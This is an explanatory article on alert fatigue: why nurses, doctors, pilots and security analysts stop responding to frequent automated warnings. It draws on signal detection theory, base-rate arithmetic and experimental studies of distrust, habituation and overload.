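# Alert fatigue: why people ignore repeated automated warnings, and how this makes their decisions inconsistent

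## What is alert fatigue, and when is a decision inconsistent?

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's appropriate responses to automated warnings when there are too many warnings or they are too often irrelevant. An alert is any signal from an automated system that is meant to make a person look at something or act on it. Alert fatigue affects nurses who use bedside monitors, doctors who see pop-up messages in prescribing software, and security analysts who use detectors to watch a company's network. In hospitals it is usually called alarm fatigue. People with alert fatigue seldom ignore every alert. They respond to some and ignore others, so two patients in the same condition, or two defendants who did the same thing, may be treated differently.

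### One alarm, from the electrode to the decision

*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015) describes a 54-year-old man who came to hospital with chest pain. Staff connected him to a telemetry monitor, a device that picks up the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the chest and transmits it wirelessly. Its software counts heartbeats by finding the sharp spike that each beat leaves in the signal. This man's spikes were too low to detect reliably, so the software undercounted. All night the monitor gave alarms for "low voltage" and for "asystole", which means that the heart has stopped.

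The nurse checked on the patient several times and always found him well. The nurse also paged the doctor on duty, who examined him and the alarms and was not worried. Both thought the monitor was misreading the signal, and they were right, because he would not have seemed well if his heart had stopped. They then silenced all of his telemetry alarms. Nobody on the unit watched the tracings continuously, and nobody checked on him for about four hours. In the morning the nurse found him cold and without a pulse. The cause of death remained unclear, but the staff suspected a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Pelter and Drew think this would probably have set off a working alarm, and that the man might then have been saved.

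Overriding an alert means dismissing it or going ahead despite it. An override is appropriate if the alert did not warrant action in that case. The early overrides met that standard, because the nurse checked the patient, found him alive and left. Silencing the monitor was different, because it dismissed every later alarm before anyone could know the cause. Pelter and Drew call it an error that contributed to his death. They also note that the staff could have switched the monitor to an electrode position with a stronger signal.

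The nurse and the doctor were there to provide human oversight. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes this as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper is about systems that make decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit, rather than heart monitors, but alerts matter in those systems too. The EDPS wants an automated benefits system to alert an official when, say, a claimant's income records conflict with the income declared. Nobody can watch every case, so the alerts determine which cases the official checks, and the oversight is worth little if the official has stopped responding to them.

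### Four outcomes, for the system and for the person

A warning system can either alert or stay silent, and each can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) classifies them using signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how a detector separates signals from noise. The person using the system then decides what to do, so each of the four outcomes can end well or badly.

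| Is the condition present? | What the system does | Outcome for the system | If the person acts | If the person does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alerts | Hit | Right: the condition gets attention | Wrong: an ignored alert |
| Yes | Stays silent | Miss | Right: the person found it unaided | Wrong: nobody noticed |
| No | Alerts | False alarm | Wrong: needless action | Right: an appropriate override |
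| No | Stays silent | Correct rejection | Wrong: needless action | Right: nothing needed doing |

A miss is the system's failure to alert when it should. If the system gives a true alert and the person does nothing, that is an ignored alert. Engineers can reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but this usually causes more false alarms too, and people may then ignore more of the true alerts. The threshold, the level of evidence at which the system gives an alert, controls this tradeoff. Makers of heart monitors set it low because they never want to miss a dangerous rhythm. In the study that Pelter and Drew cite from their own intensive care units, 88.8 percent of 12,671 arrhythmia alarms were false. Figures like this are high largely because real emergencies are rare.

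### From crying wolf to alarm fatigue

The older name for alert fatigue is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to alerts after experiencing false alarms. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is about this "false alarm effect", with chapters on the pacing of warnings, how people protect themselves under time pressure, and attempts to regain credibility by explaining why earlier alarms were false. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) measured the effect in 138 students while alarms interrupted their work on a task. He varied the share of true alarms between 25, 50 and 75 percent. About 90 percent of the students left some alarms unanswered, and responded at roughly the rate they expected alarms to be true.

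Hospitals began paying attention to alarm fatigue after patients died. The Maryland Office of Health Care Quality (2006) described a patient who lay on the floor for almost half an hour while a "leads fail" alarm sounded, which means that electrodes have lost contact. No one responded to the alarm until housekeeping staff found the patient, and resuscitation failed. Alarms had sounded almost continuously on that unit, and the staff regarded this one as low priority. In 2010, a death at a well-known academic medical centre drew much wider attention. The monitor had given repeated low-heart-rate alarms, but no one working that day recalled hearing them. Pelter and Drew recount that the federal agency that runs Medicare concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a warning about alarms in 2013 and made alarm safety a national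 goal in 2014.

Other fields have since adopted the idea. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes an online gaming platform where engineers received about 300,000 alerts a day from more than ten thousand rules. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) raises concerns about "emergency fatigue" among the public. In this field, small differences in tide or coastline can determine whether a storm causes damage. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) applies the idea to people who oversee AI systems.

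### What the term covers, and what it does not

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alert fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined it only loosely or not at all. Under the paper's proposed working definition for healthcare, repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms (alarms that call for no action) leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness, which raises the risk of late or inadequate responses. Security researchers have tried to define alert fatigue numerically. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), one sufficient sign is that the share of alerts on which analysts reach no decision exceeds a site-specific limit. This is easy to compute, but a centre could also exceed the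 limit because half its analysts were off sick, even if the rest were as attentive as ever.

In all these fields, alert fatigue means that people's responses get worse because of the alerts themselves. But an analyst who skips an alert after learning that the nightly backup always triggers it is well informed, and *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* calls this kind of learning rational. It becomes fatigue when people also skip alerts that warrant action. It is hard to tell rational skipping from fatigue using a log of dismissed alerts, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

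Despite its name, alert fatigue is not the same as tiredness. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many of them often did not feel fatigued by alerts they recognised at a glance and cancelled, a routine that one doctor called "so mindless". Even a well-rested doctor can cancel alerts this way. Tiredness can add to alert fatigue, and some of the doctors named their mood and other kinds of fatigue, along with poorly timed and irrelevant alerts, as separate factors that contribute to it.

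Someone watching a quiet radar screen tends to detect fewer of the rare blips as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. It comes from monotony, whereas alert fatigue comes from too many signals. Decision fatigue is the disputed idea that people decide worse after making many decisions of any kind, whether or not a machine prompted them. Rest ought to help with both the vigilance decrement and decision fatigue, but it doesn't change a monitor's record of false alarms, so a nurse who has good reason to distrust the monitor on Friday still has that reason on Monday. One of the doctors in Newton and colleagues' study said that an error restores attention for a time, but doctors go back to clicking through alerts when nothing more goes wrong.

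Automation bias is closer to the opposite mistake, in which a person accepts a system's output without enough checking. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. A nurse with alert fatigue instead doubts an alert that is correct. A person can have both problems at once, distrusting a system's alerts while too readily accepting its silence.

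### Compliance and reliance

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, take two terms for this from earlier work by Meyer. Compliance is acting when the system alerts. Reliance is refraining from action, or from checking, when it is silent. Each has its own measure of how far the person ought to go along with the system:

- positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of alerts that are true;
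- negative predictive value = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses), the share of silences that are true.

When a condition is rare, the positive predictive value falls and the negative predictive value rises. Manzey and colleagues built this into their laboratory task by varying how often faults occurred. When faults were rarest, only one alert in ten was true, while the absence of an alert correctly indicated no fault about 98 percent of the time. An operator who learns from experience with such a system will come to dismiss its alerts and feel safe when there are none, and will usually be right to. But in the other 2 percent of cases without an alert, there is a real fault that only a person who still checks can find. Silence is informative only while the alarms are on. In the hospital case the staff had switched them off, so four quiet hours gave no information about the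 patient.

In Meyer's theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, independently of each other. The evidence is mixed. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid, which is the expected loss of compliance. They also followed the target less accurately before any alert had sounded, probably because they kept glancing at the gauge when they could have trusted the aid's silence. That would mean the false alarms reduced reliance too.

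That result is evidence against assuming that people who ignore alerts also trust silence too much. But it comes from groups of about eight students, in a task where the gauge sat on the same screen and failed on half of all trials. Checking it took little effort and often turned something up. On a night ward, checking means walking down the corridor and rarely turns anything up, so misplaced trust in silence is probably more common there than in the laboratory.

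### When a decision is inconsistent

Decisions are inconsistent if they differ between cases that are alike in every respect that should matter. Suppose two patients' monitors give the same asystole alarm, but staff hurry to only one bed. If they know that the second patient has a loose electrode, that alarm is more likely to be false, so the different responses are not inconsistent. They are inconsistent if the second alarm merely came after a run of false ones from other beds, or while a nurse with different habits was on duty, because these differences have nothing to do with either patient.

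People can also be consistently wrong. The staff in the Maryland case regarded "leads fail" as a low-priority alarm. A ward that ignored every such alarm would be treating its patients consistently, but it would endanger all of them. Psychologists call this kind of steady error "bias" and unwanted variation in judgments "noise".

Less alert fatigue can mean more inconsistent decisions. If staff hear 100 alarms, ten of them true, and can't tell which, ignoring them all leaves ten patients without help. Answering a random 50 would reach about five of the ten, which is better for the patients as a group, but which five get help is down to chance. Most of Bliss's students likewise answered some alarms and ignored others. Manzey and colleagues note that someone who strictly weighed benefits against drawbacks would answer every alarm or none, depending on whether enough of them were true to be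 worth the trouble.

To find an error that staff make consistently, an auditor has to learn which patients were really in danger. Inconsistency is easier to find in one respect, because the auditor only has to compare similar cases and see that staff treated them differently, without knowing which decision was right.

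## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alerts when the condition it looks for is rare. If there are ten real cases among thousands of normal ones, the detector can give at most ten true alerts. Each normal case has only a small chance of triggering a false alert, but there are so many of them that the false alerts can outnumber the true ones.

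### From base rate to positive predictive value

Three numbers determine the positive predictive value:

- the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases in which the condition is really present;
- the sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that trigger an alert;
- the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal cases that trigger one anyway.

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

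The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 cases and 10 of them are real, a base rate of 0.1 percent. The detector has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It catches nearly all of the 10 real cases, but it also alerts on 5 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 500 false alerts. Only about 10 of the roughly 510 alerts are true, or under 2 percent. The table compares this detector with a better one and with one that has a higher threshold.

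| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| Better detector | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9.0% |
| Higher threshold | 90% | 0.5% | 9.0 | 50.0 | 15.3% |

Odds make it easier to see why so few alerts are true. Before any alert, the odds that a given case is real are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies those odds by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-positive rate. For the original detector, that ratio is about 20, so an alert is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 50. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent, as low as the base rate.

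People use "false alarm rate" to mean either the share of normal cases that trigger an alert or the share of alerts that are false. With the original detector, 5 percent of normal cases trigger an alert, and 98 percent of alerts are false. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 5 percent to a hospital where nearly every alarm will be false.

The same detector can also give mostly true alarms in one place and mostly false ones in another. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search images of baggage with an automated aid. Thirty percent of the bags held forbidden items such as knives and guns. For every 100 bags, the most reliable aid gave 27 true alarms and 7 false ones, so 79 percent of its alarms were true. If only one bag in 1,000 held a forbidden item, an aid with the same sensitivity and false-positive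 rate would give about 111 false alarms for each true one.

This problem is worse for heart monitors because they check continuously. At 70 beats a minute, the software checks about 100,000 beats a day, so a false alarm on one beat in 10,000 would mean ten false alarms per patient per day. In the intensive care study that Pelter and Drew cite, about 11 percent of the arrhythmia alarms were true, which is within the table's range. UNC School of Nursing's *Modern monitoring systems contribute to alarm fatigue in hospitals* attributes most of the false ones to weak algorithms, unsuitable settings, technical malfunctions and brief events that need no treatment, such as a short spike in heart rate. Better engineering could therefore remove many of them, but the rarer the emergency, the lower the false-positive rate has to be before staff notice much difference.

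### What a higher threshold does

Many detectors calculate a score for each case and give an alert when the score passes a threshold. Cases with a real problem tend to score higher than normal ones, but the two groups overlap, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss more real problems.

Signal detection theory keeps the position of the threshold apart from the detector's ability to tell the two groups apart. The measure of that ability is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

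d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The original detector has a d′ of about 4.0 and the better detector about 4.7. The version with the higher threshold has a d′ of about 3.9, so it is roughly the original detector with a different threshold. In this example, raising the threshold increases the share of alerts that are true more than using the better detector does, but it also misses about one more case in ten. Changing a real threshold can have an effect of this size. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* found that lowering the limit for an oxygen alarm from 88 to 80 percent saturation cut alarms by 88 percent.

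### Why designers still set thresholds low

Designers usually choose a low threshold because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*). This reasoning is sound for a single alert. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth giving whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 101. By that standard, a designer would accept up to 100 false alarms for each true one, and the original detector gives only about 50.

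A designer may count each false alarm as a fixed loss, such as a minute of a nurse's time. If each one also makes the nurse less likely to answer the next alarm, that estimate is too low. Designers may also overlook the total number of false alarms when they judge each alarm on its own. Suppose ten devices watch one patient, each with a false-positive rate of 5 percent per check, and their errors are independent. In any round of checks on a healthy patient, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

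Manufacturers also set thresholds low to avoid blame. They have to answer for a patient who dies without an alarm sounding, but if a nurse ignores a true alarm after 50 false ones, the log shows that the device worked and the nurse has to answer for it. Hospitals could choose their own limits, but AHRQ's *Reducing safety hazards monitor alert and alarm fatigue* reports that most accept the factory settings, so the threshold on a ward is often set by a company whose staff don't work there.

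### The machine and the person as one detector

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses the automated monitor and its operator as a single detector. The machine alerts the operator, who may then look at the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. Both work from noisy evidence, and they share some of the noise. A loose electrode, for example, spoils the heart tracing for both the nurse and the software. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator deals with alerts, so they recommend setting the machine with the operator's workload in mind. Signal detection theory suits this analysis because it can measure a person, a machine or the two together on the same scale, as *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out.

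A much simpler calculation than theirs gives the idea. Assume that a person either acts on an alert or ignores it, and answers true and false alerts equally often. Then:

share of real cases caught = sensitivity × response rate

If staff act on half of the original detector's alerts, they catch only 49.5 percent of real cases, despite its 99 percent sensitivity. At the higher threshold, the detector flags only 90 percent of real cases, but if staff act on 90 percent of its alerts, they catch 81 percent. They would also answer only about 53 alerts instead of 255.

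Both response rates are assumptions, but the higher threshold would catch more real cases at any response rate above 55 percent, well below the assumed 90 percent. This is only true if staff ignore many alerts to begin with. If they already answer 95 percent of the original detector's alerts, they catch 94 percent of real cases, which a detector with 90 percent sensitivity can't match even if staff answer every alert. Before raising a threshold, a hospital would need to know how many true alarms its staff currently answer.

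Some evidence suggests that people respond more readily when a larger share of alerts are true. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people act on alerts without checking them more often as the positive predictive value rises. These figures can't replace the assumed response rates, because people also check more often when the automation is worse, and a nurse who walks over to check has responded to the alarm. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants who judged security alarms did not detect significantly fewer true alarms when 86 percent of alarms were false than when 50 percent were. However, this result may not apply to nurses, who have to look after patients as well as respond to alarms.

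Wickens and Colcombe found that some extra false alarms can be worth accepting. Their student pilots steered a cursor while watching for air traffic conflicts, with an alert that was right 75 percent of the time. In one experiment the alert gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and in another, with a lower threshold, it gave 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less readily with the alerts, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. But more than half of the encounters in these experiments were real conflicts, so even with the lower threshold 72 percent of the alerts were true. The result doesn't justify a threshold at which 2 percent of alerts are true.

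### How reliable must an aid be before it helps?

In principle a person can ignore a bad aid and lose nothing. In practice, as Wickens and Colcombe note, people may go on depending on one when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps at all. They defined reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right:

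reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none. A comparison scored positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77 percent), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

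Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to put on controllers' main screens. They used the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had used only its direction and statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65 percent, but the confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent is too wide for that estimate to serve as a design rule.

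They also found no statistically reliable link between positive predictive value and how much an aid helped. This seems to count against the idea that a system is useless when few of its alerts are true. In one of the studies, only 23 percent of the alerts were true, and the aid still helped students a great deal in a visual search. But 23 percent was the lowest value in the set, and it was more than ten times the original detector's. In most of the studies, participants also had no other task to do.

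There is less evidence that aids do harm than the 70 percent figure suggests. Only two of the 12 studies contained any comparison in which people did worse with an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover at all. In one of them, the joystick-and-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, two imperfect aids were each right on 60 percent of trials, and on average the students who used them did worse at both tasks than students with no aid. Although the two aids were equally reliable, students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse than unaided students at detecting failures, while those whose aid missed failures were not.

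Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested the 70 percent line with 65 engineering students, who monitored engine gauges during a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. The alarms gave no false alerts but missed some failures, and the worst alarm detected only 68.75 percent. Students without an alarm detected about 70 percent of failures, while students with the worst alarm detected about 90 percent. An alarm just below the line therefore still helped. However, eye tracking showed that students with the worst alarm watched the gauges as much as students with no alarm did, and their steering got worse over the half-hour session.

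High reliability does not guarantee a large benefit. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3, which can be right about 93 percent of the time when half the cases contain a signal. They used its advice so little that they worked with the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people worked with each other.

Overall reliability is a poor measure of a detector for rare conditions. The original detector in the table is right in 95 percent of the 10,000 cases, far above any estimate of the crossover, but under 2 percent of its alerts are true. A detector that never gave an alert would be right in 99.9 percent. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly stayed silent, but below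 the interval when they left out correct silences. They concluded that a correct silence should improve a tool's score only if it gives the controller useful information.

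## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. In learned distrust, people learn that a system's alerts are usually false and stop believing them. In habituation, they react less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. In overload, they have more alerts or other work than they can handle. All three would produce the same log of dismissed alerts, but they lead to different predictions.

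| Mechanism | Responses should fall when | Responses should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | a smaller share of the alerts are true | people find that the alerts have become more accurate |
| Habituation | the same signal keeps coming back | people have a break from it, or it looks or sounds different |
| Overload | more alerts or tasks compete for attention | the load drops |

### Learned distrust

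The most direct evidence for distrust comes from experiments that vary the share of true alarms. In Bliss's experiment, about 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to that share, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none. Bliss also varied the urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the students' main task, and both changed response rates only modestly.

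People also respond more slowly when few warnings are true. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of the warnings were true, but clearly more slowly when only 25 percent were.

Frequent false alarms can make even trained people slower to respond to warnings of danger. In *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation* (1998), Cafarelli had US Air Force pilots fly an F-16 simulator with a missile warning sensor set to one of three false alarm rates. As the rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less and took longer to react to its alerts, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred to keep some of its automation running rather than turn it off.

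### Why matching is a poor policy

Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it produces more errors than a simpler rule. Suppose a person can't tell true alarms from false ones. If p is the share of alarms that are true and r is the share that the person answers, then:

share of right decisions = (r × p) + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 percent of the time. A person who matches their response rate to the share of true alarms, and so answers 75 percent of them, is right only 62.5 percent of the time, because they miss some true alarms and still answer some false ones. If 25 percent of alarms are true, a person who ignores all of them is right 75 percent of the time, and one who matches is again right 62.5 percent of the time.

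This calculation counts both kinds of error equally. If ignoring a true alarm does k times as much harm as answering a false one, it is better to answer every alarm when p, the share of alarms that are true, is above 1 ÷ (1 + k), and to answer none when p is below it. When 25 percent of alarms are true, for example, answering all of them is better if k is above 3. Answering only some alarms is never better than both answering all and answering none, because the alarms a person picks are no more likely to be true than the rest.

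Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who match are reluctant to ignore every alarm, so they settle for answering some. Answering a few may also have a practical benefit that the formula leaves out, because it lets people find out if the system improves.

### Averages can hide what individuals do

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 students. The students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies by doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. In every condition, the system caught 80 percent of the faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40 percent of the good ones. Only the frequency of faults differed, so the share of alarms that were true was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and the experimenters then told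 them how accurate the system was. Students earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those with the least accurate alarms answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70 or 90 percent of the time answered nearly all. The number of alarms can't explain this difference. The fault rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers for the group with the least accurate alarms and about 72 for the group with the most accurate, so overload or habituation would predict the opposite result.

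Most students were not probability matching, although the averages resembled it. Among the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of alarms. Another 16 left many unanswered, but usually answered a larger share than were true. The remaining three answered nearly every alarm.

Schuler and Yang found a similar split as people gained experience, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Their 41 students steered a simulated drone and searched photographs for people, with the help of an automated aid. 70 percent of the aid's alarms were true. Over 100 trials, the average share of alarms that students acted on without checking the photographs rose from 29 to 54 percent, closer to the share that were true. But few students were near that average. The number who acted without checking on more than 90 percent of alarms rose from 4 to about 16, while about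 15 still almost never did.

These results don't rule out matching in Bliss's experiment, where the 90 percent figure is based on individuals. His students may have had less practice or less information about the alarms. But the later experiments show that when the staff of a ward or control room answer half their alarms overall, some of them may be answering nearly all and others almost none.

### When people can check an alarm

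People who distrust an alarm can check it themselves instead of ignoring it. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open a menu and inspect a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies.

When only 10 percent of the alarms were true, students checked almost all of them, and no student ignored more than 90 percent. The experimenters had expected students to ignore most of these alarms and to check most often when 50 percent were true. Students made the right decision on 98 percent of the alarms when 10 percent were true, compared with 82 percent when 70 percent were true and they more often acted without checking.

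Students also treated equal risks differently. When 90 percent of the alarms were true, many acted at once and accepted a 10 percent chance of reworking a good container. But they checked when only 10 percent were true, even though ignoring an alarm then carried the same chance of error. Both errors were scored the same, so the students seem to have decided for themselves that missing a fault is worse. Manzey and colleagues think the chemical plant story may have encouraged this, or that people generally prefer a mistake made by following a system to one made by ignoring it.

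Making checks more laborious had little effect. In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but only three of them ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They could again use the eight-second check, but when only 10 percent of the alarms were true, students now ignored most of them. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90 percent. When 30 percent of the alarms were true, checking remained the most common response.

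People seem more likely to ignore an alarm they distrust when they are also overloaded. Students who doubted an alarm checked it when they had time and ignored it when they were too busy. Manzey and colleagues note that Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found a stronger cry-wolf effect when people had more work to do.

Real checks are rarely as quick or conclusive as those in the experiments. The experiments also made acting on an alarm unrealistically easy. It took only a click, so people in real jobs may act on good alarms less readily than these students did.

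### Habituation to familiar warnings

Computer security warnings are useful for studying habituation because people see the same message many times. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people viewing repeated warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repeats. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

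*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured behaviour as well as brain activity, because a drop in brain activity may only mean that a familiar image takes less effort to recognise. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention to warnings declined during the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions that the apps requested. They heeded these warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings changed appearance.

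Distrust alone can't easily explain these results. A night's rest or a new colour gives people no information about whether a warning is accurate, yet both helped to restore attention.

The evidence from clinics is weaker, but many researchers still treat habituation as the core of alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition in which doctors respond less to one type of alert as they gradually become "desensitized to it". In a trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. That fits habituation, but the doctors may also have learned that the alerts seldom led to a recruit.

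In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested overload against habituation, which they call desensitisation, as explanations for alert fatigue. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they should have accepted a new reminder less often as time passed after its launch.

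Only six new reminders had enough data for this test. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and they probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to each new reminder, but not against habituation in general. The clinicians already received a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had grown used to the format as a whole, a new reminder would have had little novelty even at first. Ancker and colleagues say that such heavy exposure may have hidden an effect.

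### Overload in the clinic

Ancker and colleagues studied overload with far more data, including nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They compared clinicians by how much work they did, how complex it was, and how many of their alerts were repeats. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

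Workload, whether measured by patients or visits, had no detectable effect on the share of reminders clinicians accepted. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The results for drug alerts were less clear because clinicians accepted under 1 percent of them, which left little room for acceptance to fall.

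Ancker and colleagues conclude that complex work and uninformative alerts overload clinicians. The 30 percent drop in acceptance may have a simpler explanation. A clinician who has time to act on one reminder per visit will accept 33 percent of them when there are three and 25 percent when there are four, which is a drop of a quarter without any loss of attention. The clinicians typically received about three reminders per visit, so limited time could account for much of the drop.

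Overload, habituation and distrust could each explain why clinicians override repeated reminders, because repeats add to the load, are familiar and are usually uninformative. Some clinicians may also have made the same decision again. They overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it.

Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they took, explains this. The same kind of difference could also have affected the results that support overload, because the study did not assign alerts to clinicians at random.

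A randomised trial gives better evidence that message volume matters. It sent health workers public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds that a recipient remembered a message's content by 41 percent. However, the trial measured memory, and people can act properly on a message and then forget it.

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, separated the effect of recent exposure to alerts from the effect of having many alerts in a single visit. They followed one alert for 41 months, across 55,649 visits to 418 doctors at UCLA Health, a university health system in Los Angeles. The alert appeared, without interrupting the doctor, when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. Doctors responded by recording a diagnosis, opening guidance, or confirming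 that they had dealt with the result.

Doctors who had seen more than 720 reminders of any kind in the previous 90 days had 62 percent lower odds of responding than doctors who had seen fewer than 125. If the less exposed doctors responded half the time, the more exposed doctors would respond about 28 percent of the time. Three or more other reminders in the same visit reduced the odds by only 22 percent.

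Doctors with 125 to 333 recent reminders responded slightly more often than those with fewer, and the odds of a response fell only above that range. The upper group's 720 reminders amount to just eight a day. These figures can't serve as a general limit, and *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate.

In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in these visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Doctors' responses then fell gradually over many months, as their cumulative exposure to reminders rose. This looks more like learning or habituation than a lack of time during the visit, which should have reduced responses at once.

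The fall in responses to the depression alert could also be partly due to the alert getting older. Murad and colleagues adjusted for many features of doctors and patients, but their listed adjustments did not include the date or each doctor's number of visits. However, the fall began before two obvious disruptions, a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020.

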